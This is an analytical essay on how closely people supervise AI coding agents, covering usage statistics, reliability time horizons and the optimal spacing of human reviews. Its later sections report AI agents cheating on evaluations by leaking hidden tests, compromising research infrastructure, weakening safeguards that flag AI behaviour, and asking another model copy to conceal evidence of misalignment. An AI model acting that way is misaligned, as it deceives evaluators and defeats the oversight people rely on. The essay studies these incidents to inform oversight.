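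The very longest turns matter less because they are so rare. In the Jellyfish data, they produced about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) per turn as turns below the 90th percentile, but they can account for at most about 2% of all commits. A doubling of the 99.9th-percentile turn length is therefore a sign of what the most ambitious users are doing, but it is weak evidence of how closely people supervise agents in general.

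Jellyfish found that people were involved for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. This comparison overstates the difference in attention, because the share of time people are involved falls automatically as turns get longer. The amount of code is more worrying. The long turns with little supervision added an average of about 11,800 lines each, too much for anyone to read properly in a few minutes.

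### People still push back

Baumann and colleagues also found that users interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns and pushed back after another 46%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its work had failed. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while agents improved a great deal. The rates would probably have fallen if better agents were making people passive. But people may have been giving better agents harder work, which would keep the rates up even if they were checking each piece less carefully.

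Over the same months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50%. Baumann and colleagues call these sessions vibe coding, and developers pushed back in them about as often as in other sessions.

They may not have been checking the same things, though. An automated scan found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 where people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 where people wrote it all. Someone who tries a password-reset page and complains about the layout has pushed back without checking where the reset codes go. The comparison is rough, since a single scanning rule produced a third of the findings and people may use vibe coding for different kinds of project. Still, it suggests that the number of corrections can hold steady while effective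 checking declines.

Claude Code can write a plan before it changes any code, and reviewing that plan seems to be a popular checkpoint. Presenting the finished plan makes up only about 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last step before 14.7% of interruptions. People apparently choose to intervene when a plan is complete and nothing has yet gone wrong, which is a sensible use of limited attention.

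Baumann and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about whether the agent or its users stop the work more often. They found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The results may differ partly because Baumann and colleagues appear to count only the agent's use of a special question tool, whereas Anthropic had Claude classify why each turn ended. The two studies also cover different users. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, I would not rely on agents' own questions as a substitute for human checks.

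The *SWE-chat* results have other limits. The developers are early adopters who chose to make their logs public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions in which the developer gave up on the agent's work altogether are usually missing from the data. A language model labelled which messages were pushback and agreed with human labels 79% of the time, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower than 46%.

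An independent study of different tools found a similar pattern. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) examined 11,579 sessions in the code editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot. It found that developers rarely specify a whole task at the start. They refine their requests and manage the agent throughout the session, though they also hand over some of the work of understanding and checking the code.

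### About ten actions for each prompt

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each human prompt led to about ten actions on average, occasionally more than 100.

Other sources give similar numbers. The *SWE-chat* totals come to almost nine tool calls per prompt. *Codified Context* (2026), which covers one software project over 70 days, counted 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 autonomous agent steps, or about six steps per prompt. In ordinary interactive use, people write to the agent far more often than the developer in the account-system example, who checked once every 750 actions. None of these figures measures change over time. A prompt is also an effective checkpoint only if the person looked at the previous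 work before writing it.

Prompts from users who knew more about the subject set off more actions. Claude rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, partly by how precise their directions were and what they asked it to verify. Novices' prompts set off about five actions and experts' about 12. But experts also do different kinds of work. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale added only 9% more actions, or about 40% from bottom to top.

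Novices checked in most often relative to the work done, yet only 15% of their sessions ended in success that Anthropic could verify, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. An expert may need fewer prompts because the first one was better, which is another reason not to treat a low density of check-ins as a sign of carelessness.

People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions about how to do the work. Claude took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made most of the planning decisions, compared with about eight in sessions where the user made most of the execution decisions. Whether checkpoints are thinning may therefore depend on whether people start to delegate planning as well.

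Most of these records come from software, so scientists are a useful comparison. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that they asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The exchanges were mostly questions and answers in a chat, so they indicate how people treat AI output but not how they supervise an agent over a long task. They would also miss any checks that scientists made in the laboratory and didn't mention to ChatGPT.

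### More agents for each person

Checkpoints are thinning most clearly inside AI companies, more because of the number of agents than the length of their turns. Before June 2026, the coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time in total than its people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 times as long, and in November OpenAI reported 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

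For a researcher who spends two hours a day on review, that cuts the time for each agent-workday from 39 minutes to 21. The actual drop in attention could be smaller, because more of OpenAI's agent use now goes to monitoring training runs, and an agent doing that may spend hours waiting. The researcher could also be spending more of the day on review, but keeping to August's 39 minutes per agent-workday would take almost four hours a day.

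Much of this work happens at the same time. At their daily peak, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run an average of at least four agents at once, including sub-agents. Even if each agent's turns are short, its output could go unread for a long time, since one person can't read four outputs at once. The median researcher's daily use of agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, also rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, though part of that rise could reflect more expensive models.

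According to OpenAI's September report, most of the agents' output in January was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were doing more of every kind of research activity, and their use for technical help had grown notably. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their work, which matches how decisions are divided in Claude Code. So far, people using either company's tools seem to be giving up checkpoints within a task faster than they give up the choice of task.

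Some checks by colleagues may also be disappearing. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. A second person looked at the experiment in these sessions, although they weren't set up as oversight. Researchers can now ask an agent instead. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

People also appear to intervene less in tasks of a given length. At OpenAI, the share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without human intervention doubled between March and October, although researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights the percentage by how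 long the work would take people, so it approximates human-equivalent hours, though some of the ratings come from Claude itself.

In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. If the engineer had directed each step, there would have been several checkpoints instead of one, though the one that remained came before deployment, the change that mattered most.

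### Which densities have fallen

The answer depends on what one counts:

| Measure | What has happened | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human approvals per action | Fallen | Good for Claude Code, because the default has changed |
| Interruptions and corrections per turn | Roughly stable | Moderate, from volunteers' logs |
| Human prompts per hour of a single agent's run time | Little sign of a fall in typical interactive use | Moderate, but individual habits may have changed |
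| Human attention per agent-workday at OpenAI | Probably fallen | Fair, since agent work has grown much faster than people could add reviewing time |
| Interventions per human-equivalent hour at AI companies | Probably fallen | Indirect, from tasks that agents finish alone or lead |
| Human checks per irreversible action | Unknown | None of these sources reports a trend |

The last row matters most for judging whether an agent could do serious damage before a person notices. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible doesn't show how many of those actions a person saw beforehand. Neither company's figures include the longest unsupervised stretch in human-equivalent hours or how much work agents do in sessions with nobody present.

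Some of this would be easy to publish. OpenAI already estimates how long a person would need for each delegated task and records whether anyone intervened, so it could report monthly interventions per 100 human-equivalent hours. Anthropic estimates that the average market value of the tasks people give Claude Code rose 27% between October and April. If the typical session still had four turns in April, which monthly turn counts would show, each turn covered about a quarter more work by value than in October.

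## Does a 50% horizon show how long an agent can be left alone?

An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success would fail at about half of 12-hour tasks, but a developer who reads only the horizon might decide to leave it alone with them. The 50% horizon is better suited to comparing two agents, because success changes fastest with task length around the 50% point, so a small difference in ability is easiest to see there.

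The developer could use the 80% or 99% horizon as a limit instead. But nobody knows the 99% horizon of any current agent to within a factor of ten, and an agent can do harm even when it succeeds at its task.

### Failing at a task and doing harm

An agent with a higher success rate can do more harm. Imagine two agents that build password-reset pages. The first succeeds half the time. Nearly all its failures are pages that don't load, but one failure in 100 damages the customer database, so it does harm in one job out of 200. The second succeeds 99 times in 100, but one in 50 of the pages counted as successes passes every test while exposing the reset codes. It therefore does harm in about one job out of 50, about four times as often as the first.

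Those numbers are invented, but OpenAI had a similar experience in 2026. From January to July, its agents generally became more successful at researchers' tasks. On 20 July, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In October it reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A success rate doesn't count events like these, and an agent could cause one in the first minute of a task it goes on to complete.

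Horizons at higher reliability are still relevant, because some failures are harmful and an agent that fails less often will usually do less harm.

### Horizons at 80% and 99%

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of ruining the task in every minute of it, where the minutes are those a human would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon, T₅₀, as its half-life:

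p = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 71% of six-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = T₅₀ × log₂(1/p)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32. For 99% success the factor is 0.0145, so a 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

METR's logistic curve gives a different answer, which depends on how steeply the agent's success falls. Two published horizons are enough to work out that slope. At 80% success, the odds of succeeding are four to one, so the slope b in METR's formula is

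b = ln 4 / log₂(T₅₀/T₈₀)

A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, so the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon halved ln 99 / b times.

METR first published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 of 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. These figures give a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes on the half-life curve and about nine seconds on the logistic curve. METR then corrected its fitting. In its March note on modelling assumptions, it put the 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and implied an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. If the 80% horizon is 65 minutes, the logistic slope b is 0.40, and the 99% horizon is 12 hours halved about 11.5 times, or about 15 seconds.

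| Success rate | Half-life curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 50 min | 65 min |
| 90% | 1 hour 50 min | 16 min |
| 95% | 53 min | 4 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 15 seconds |

Both curves start from the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 40. Even if the curves agreed, the answer would be imprecise because the 50% horizon is itself uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which on the half-life curve puts the 99% horizon between five minutes and nearly an hour.

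Newer models reportedly succeed half the time on tasks that take a human a working week. For such an agent, the half-life curve gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. The logistic curve gives about 50 seconds if the agent's slope is the same as Opus 4.6's. That is a big assumption, though METR found that using one slope for all models predicted unseen results better than giving each model its own.

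### Which curve is closer?

The half-life curve fits Opus 4.6 badly at the 80% horizon, which it puts at nearly four hours, while METR's fit gives about one. But METR's fit has a problem too, because agents occasionally fail very easy tasks and its logistic curve can account for those failures only by becoming shallower everywhere.

METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This imaginary model was strictly better than the real one, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Those figures imply that the 99% horizon rises from 15 seconds to about four minutes. A few failures on easy tasks therefore greatly affect the 99% horizon, the estimate that would matter most to somebody deciding when to check the work.

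A third option is the Weibull curve, a version of the half-life model that lets the failure rate change during the task. In METR's tests, it predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve. Fitted through the same two points, 12 hours at 50% and 65 minutes at 80%, it gives a 99% horizon of about five seconds. The logistic curve's 99% horizon is therefore short mostly because the 50% and 80% horizons are so far apart, and any curve that passes through both points is likely to give a short one.

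The choice of curve matters much less for ranking agents. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to AI results on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Both curves gave much the same ranking of models and horizons of similar size. The paper calls METR's curve a convenient form that does not explain how an AI's reasoning gets worse as problems get harder. The half-life model is easier to test because it offers an explanation.

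If an agent has a constant chance of going wrong in each minute, repeated runs of the same long task should often include both successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found in METR's data that in 83% of cases an agent either succeeded in every run of a task or failed in every run. If the runs were independent and success depended only on task length, the expected figure would be about 60%. Much of the failure therefore comes from particular tasks that an agent can't do, rather than from random slips.

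The average success rate on 12-hour tasks may therefore be a poor guide to the developer's own 12-hour task, where the agent's chance of success could be close to 0% or 100%. The developer would probably learn more from a few trial runs on a copy of the project than from the horizon.

METR's use of whole tasks also matters. Under the half-life model, the first ten minutes of a 40-hour job are as safe as a separate ten-minute job, so a 99% horizon could be used as a limit on unsupervised work. The logistic curve doesn't imply that they are equally safe. An agent that can't do the job may start by misunderstanding what the developer wants and spend the other 39 hours building on the mistake.

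### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%, mainly because a 99% horizon would require many more tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 98% has a 40% chance of failing at most once in 100 runs, which would make it look at least 99% reliable. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take on them.

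Mistakes in the tasks would also matter more. METR's suite includes a set of 66 very short tasks. If one of them were broken and impossible to pass, an otherwise perfect agent would score 98.5% on the set and miss the 99% mark.

An agent may not have a 99% horizon at all. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5%, inspired by research suggesting that people fail at between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. An agent that fails even slightly more than 1% of the time, however easy the task, never reaches 99%. A person who failed that often wouldn't have a 99% horizon either. Programmers still don't need checking every few seconds, because they notice and fix many of their mistakes, and most of the rest do little damage.

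METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If the 99% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it will take just under two years to grow from ten minutes to 12 hours, or about three and a half years if it starts at 15 seconds. At that rate, agents would become reliable at tasks of a given length years after they first succeed at them half the time. But the growth rate at 99% is a guess, since nobody has measured it.

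### Success on real research tasks

METR's tasks are clearer than most real work. In its original study agents did worse on messier tasks, and in follow-up work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score. Records of real tasks therefore provide a useful check, and OpenAI has published the most detailed ones. Its November report, OpenAI's second on research acceleration, estimates how often coding agents finished researchers' tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes gives these figures:

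| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast progress, but agents were still below 50% even on tasks of two to four hours. The best models at the time reportedly had a 50% horizon of a working week on METR's new suite.

We can turn these percentages into rough horizons by drawing METR's curve through the two bands, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about two and a quarter hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. If these estimates are right, OpenAI's agents got much better at longer tasks, but the length of task that a researcher could confidently hand over barely changed.

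However, two points always fit a two-parameter curve perfectly, so the fit doesn't show whether the curve is appropriate. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October figure for the longer band had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as the length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without intervention at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Knowing which of these a job resembles would help a developer decide how long to leave an agent alone. A computer can test at least some serving code, so the gap doesn't obviously fit a common explanation for uneven progress, reported by Newsroom America, that reinforcement learning works best where a computer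 can check the answer.

There are several reasons not to read OpenAI's percentages as METR horizons:

- An intervention isn't always a rescue. A researcher may step in because the plan has changed or the agent has already done enough, as often happens in Claude Code.
- The human times may mean different things. METR times newcomers to a project, and a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take a newcomer a day. That would make OpenAI's horizons look shorter.
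- OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The rise since March may therefore overstate progress, or understate it if the tasks got harder.
- Somebody has to decide what counts as success. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Those may be the tasks a supervisor should worry about most.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides evidence from outside the AI companies. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models real tasks from its own work and compared the results with the standard it expects of employees. None of the six met that standard, including the two that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

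### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that forecasts based on METR's horizons are badly misleading because of the gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam compared these forecasts with OpenAI's records and with figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results. All the comparisons use an 80% success rate, which is more relevant to unsupervised work than the usual 50%.

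| Forecast or estimate of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon estimated from ECI scores, for matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| METR horizon estimated from ECI scores, for the best model on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row uses an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing by Naam's ratios gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes calculated above. Naam likewise finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts would predict.

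The short horizons look fairly solid for the work and the definition of success that OpenAI used. The ratios are less convincing, because most of Naam's long horizons are extrapolations that METR never measured. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour in February. On METR's trend of doubling every 3.6 months, that would have become about four hours by September. That is 20 times OpenAI's figure, rather than 133 times. Comparing matching models also reduces the gap by a factor of about four. Even a gap of 20 or 30 times would rule out using METR's horizons to decide when people can stop checking.

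Naam's article discusses three objections from critics. One is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This seems right, since 26.7 hours is so far above METR's own trend, but it weakens only the comparison with extrapolated horizons and is no reason to think the agents at OpenAI or Google are more reliable.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's, and criticises it for this. Anthropic's internal agents could be much better, but its public ones probably aren't, since Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the two leading models that fell short of Epoch's employee standard.

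The third objection is that some tasks may be impossible. METR can drop a broken task from its suite, but a researcher may ask an agent for something nobody could do, such as reproducing a bug that doesn't exist. Impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% one. If a tenth of the tasks in OpenAI's October figures were impossible, the 80% horizon for the rest would be about 26 minutes instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, it would be about 44 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore plausibly explain a factor of two or three.

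But the developer will sometimes ask for impossible things too. An agent that invents a solution and announces success could do real damage, whereas reporting the problem would take only a little of the developer's time. If the data will be used to decide how long to leave an agent alone, it would be a mistake to remove the impossible tasks without looking at what the agent did with them.

### The flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

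Most of these estimates of 80%, 90% and 95% horizons fall between a few minutes and an hour, and task length is especially uninformative over much of that range.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is. METR had fitted its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat.

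A model whose horizon goes from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both changes are tenfold. On all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used, their curves predicted unseen results better than METR's. Most of the improvement in prediction came from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. Their curves hardly changed the 50% horizons of the strongest models, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

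Their finding matters more for high-reliability horizons, even those of strong models. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, an agent will succeed at them about equally often. If it succeeds at 91% of the two-minute tasks and 89% of the 30-minute ones, its 90% horizon is somewhere between two and 30 minutes, and an error of one percentage point could move it from one end of that range to the other. A developer could not sensibly use that evidence to choose between a five-minute and a 25-minute limit.

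Horizons beyond 30 hours, where METR's older tasks stop, are also uncertain because difficulty may not keep rising with human time at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should. Difficulty could level off again for a stretch, or rise more steeply. Outside software, human time may barely predict success at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the method to video understanding, which found little correlation between human time and success, and a later study that found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of paid work.

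METR has also examined how far its estimates depend on its own choices. Its March note includes these effects for recent models:

| Change to the method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Down by perhaps 30% | Up by perhaps 20% |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | About the same for most models, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Down for most recent models |

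The human times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest tasks in a noisy set tend to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the 50% horizon of the best models. This is probably why correcting for noise pulls the two horizons closer together. METR is very unsure about the size of the correction and could not rule out a reduction in the 50% horizon of anywhere from zero to 60%.

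If both horizons moved by METR's central estimates, the 99% horizon for Opus 4.6 would rise from 15 seconds to about a minute, so the 15-second figure is probably too low. The ten-minute figure from the half-life curve may be too high, partly because the curve starts from a 50% horizon that is probably too long.

### When the agent cheats

All these calculations assume that the evaluator can tell a success from a failure. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed what was in the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

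Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with those runs:

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR trusts |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit reaches 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best models of the time.

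Counting the cheating as failure is clearly right for somebody deciding how long to leave an agent alone. Even that may be too generous, because cheating can be harder to notice than an ordinary failure. A developer who checks only whether the tests pass would accept some of Sol's cheating as finished work. Sol would then look more like the 270-hour model than the 11-hour one, and the developer would seem to have good evidence for checking less often.

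METR found the cheats because it searched for them on tasks whose answers it already knew, but the developer rebuilding the account system has no known answers to check the work against. METR also says that instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a rate measured on METR's tasks may not apply to the developer's project.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had monitored its internal agents, found relevant incidents and shared them, which suggests that it would also notice worse behaviour. But those incidents included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less visibly, because they may have learned to avoid detection. In that case, an agent with a longer horizon and fewer recorded incidents could still need more checking.

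## How the best spacing changes as agents become more reliable

Suppose the developer can fix any mistake the agent makes and only wants to waste as little time as possible. Frequent reviews take up time, while rare ones let the agent build more work on top of a mistake. Operators of large computers have long had a similar problem. Long programs sometimes crash, so operators regularly save a copy of the program's state and restart from the latest copy. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) calculates how often to save. Nobody has tested Young's result on people reviewing days of agent work, so applying it to human review is only an illustration, but it shows what the best spacing depends on.

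### The square-root rule

Let C be the time one review takes, s the amount of agent work between reviews, and M the average amount of work between failures, all in hours. (The work is in human-equivalent hours.) Reviewing every s hours costs C/s per hour of work. Failures happen once every M hours on average and typically fall about halfway between two reviews. The reviewer finds the mistake, keeps what came before it, and has the agent redo the s/2 hours that came after. That adds s/(2M) per hour of work, so the total cost is

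C/s + s/(2M)

A longer spacing reduces the first term and increases the second. Their product is always C/(2M), whatever the spacing, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

s = √(2CM)

Young's programs lose the work done since the last save when they crash, rather than the work done after a mistake, but the average loss is again half an interval. In Young's example, an IBM computer ran for 14.7 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save its state, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes.

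If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and fails at a constant rate, M is about 23 hours (16 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). If a review takes 15 minutes, the developer should review every 3.4 hours. The table compares this agent with one whose horizon is ten times longer.

| | 16-hour horizon | 160-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Mean work between failures | 23 hours | 231 hours |
| Best spacing | 3.4 hours | 10.7 hours |
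| Reviews per 100 hours of work | 29 | 9 |
| Reviews in a task as long as the horizon | 4.7 | 15 |
| Reviewing time for that task | 1.2 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Reviews and redone work, as a share of the task | 15% | 4.7% |

As tasks get longer, reviews per hour of work fall by about two thirds, but reviews per task triple. The developer should therefore schedule more reviews and space them further apart. In the 160-hour task, keeping to 4.7 reviews would raise the overhead from 4.7% to about 8% of the work, and so would keeping to a review every 3.4 hours.

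That comparison is a little unfair to people who want fixed review points, because the formula minimises the average loss and they worry mainly about the worst case. At the longer spacing, an agent can do three times as much bad work before anybody sees it.

### How well the rule holds up

*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) refines Young's formula to allow for several failures in one interval and for failures during a restart. With the developer's numbers, the refined formula gives 3.2 hours instead of 3.4. Young's formula becomes inaccurate when C is not small compared with M, which would be the case for an agent that goes wrong every 20 minutes.

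The formula also works fairly well with bad estimates. El-Sayed and Schroeder, in *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*, replayed nearly ten years of failure records from 20 computer systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The time wasted with Young's interval was usually within 2% of the time wasted with the best fixed interval, and getting M wrong by a factor of two increased the waste by only 5–10%. This matters because time horizon estimates are uncertain. If the failure rate were constant, a developer who took Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to be 66 hours when it was really 12 would waste only about 39% more time than necessary.

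Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested a similar rule on GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps. A program checked each stretch of work and sent the model back to the last accepted result if it found an error. When a check counted as one, four or 16 model calls, the intervals tried that used the fewest calls in total were four, eight and 16 steps respectively, as the team had predicted. The best interval therefore quadrupled when the calls counted per check rose sixteenfold, as a square-root rule implies, though this was with a checking program that never missed an error.

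*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test with people. The researchers watched eight people supervise real agents and found that most reviewed the result, searched the history for the first mistake, corrected it, and waited for the agent to redo the rest. They then wrote a program that schedules checks based on how long each stage takes and how accurate the agent is at each step. It schedules fewer checks as accuracy rises.

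In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time with the program's checks than with a single check at the end (229 seconds against 265). The saving was about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, tasks took slightly longer with the program's checks. People also spent 38% less time on each check, because they had fewer steps to consider.

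The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every task in the comparison contained a mistake, but at the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues gave their program, about a third of tasks would contain none, and extra checks on those tasks would only add time. The tasks also took about four minutes, so the experiment is better evidence for the trade-off behind the formula than for any particular spacing in a 16-hour task.

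### Changing one assumption at a time

The basic rule makes three unrealistic assumptions: that an hour of agent work is worth as much as an hour of the reviewer's time, that reviews catch everything, and that a review takes 15 minutes however much work it covers. The table shows how the best spacing for the agent with the 16-hour horizon changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Best spacing | Reviews in a 16-hour task |
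|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 3.4 hours | 4.7 |
| Redoing agent work costs a tenth as much | 10.7 hours | 1.5 |
| The agent must redo everything since the last review | 2.4 hours | 6.7 |
| Each hour a mistake goes unnoticed causes three more hours of damage | 1.7 hours | 9.4 |
| Reviews catch 40% of mistakes | 1.7 hours | 9.4 |
| Only five of the 15 minutes are the same for every review | 2.0 hours | 8.2 |

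These effects multiply. With cheap agent work and reviews that catch 40% of mistakes, for example, the best spacing is 5.4 hours.

**Cheap agent work** lengthens the best spacing because redoing work after a mistake costs less. Concern about delay has the same effect. The developer's agent works eight times as fast as a person, so during a 15-minute pause it could have done work that would take a person two hours. A developer who cared only about finishing early would set C to two hours and review every 9.6 hours. These effects are the formula's best support for keeping the number of reviews per task constant. If agent work becomes ten times cheaper while the horizon grows tenfold, the best spacing is 34 hours, and a 160-hour task needs the same 4.7 reviews as the 16-hour task did.

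Sometimes the reviewer can't keep the work done before a mistake, perhaps because nobody can tell where the mistake began. The agent then loses s hours of work per failure instead of s/2, and the best spacing falls to √(CM). *Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2017) gives the equivalent formula for errors that a computer detects only when it runs a check.

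**Growing damage** shortens the spacing. If the password-reset page is already live, each hour the codes stay exposed gives thieves more time to find them. The damage may also accelerate as the agent builds on its mistake. If it grows with the square of the time a mistake goes unnoticed, and this damage is the main loss, the best spacing grows only with the cube root of M. A tenfold longer horizon would then lengthen the spacing 2.2 times and increase the reviews per task 4.6 times.

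*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a related model of what share of an agent's actions people should review when errors spread through unreviewed work. In its example, if the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. If the harm is 80% of the cost, people should review 92% of actions, and if it exceeds the cost, they should review everything. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that a fairly modest rise in expected harm can greatly increase the share of actions people should review.

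**Missed mistakes** also make it better to review more often, because a mistake that gets past one review continues until a later one catches it. If each review catches a share r of the mistakes present, the best spacing is multiplied by √(r/(2 − r)). The spacing halves when r is 40%, roughly the rate at which participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study found and fixed silent defects.

This assumes that every review has a fresh chance of finding the mistake. A developer who never looks at how the page stores its reset codes will miss the same fault at every review, so reviewing twice as often would mostly double the time spent on review. A different reviewer, or a test aimed at the reset codes, would probably help more.

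A missed mistake can also end up in the saved copy that the developer would go back to. In *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) consider errors that become easier to detect as they grow. Their simplest remedy is to keep two saved versions, because the newer one may contain an error that was too small for the check to detect.

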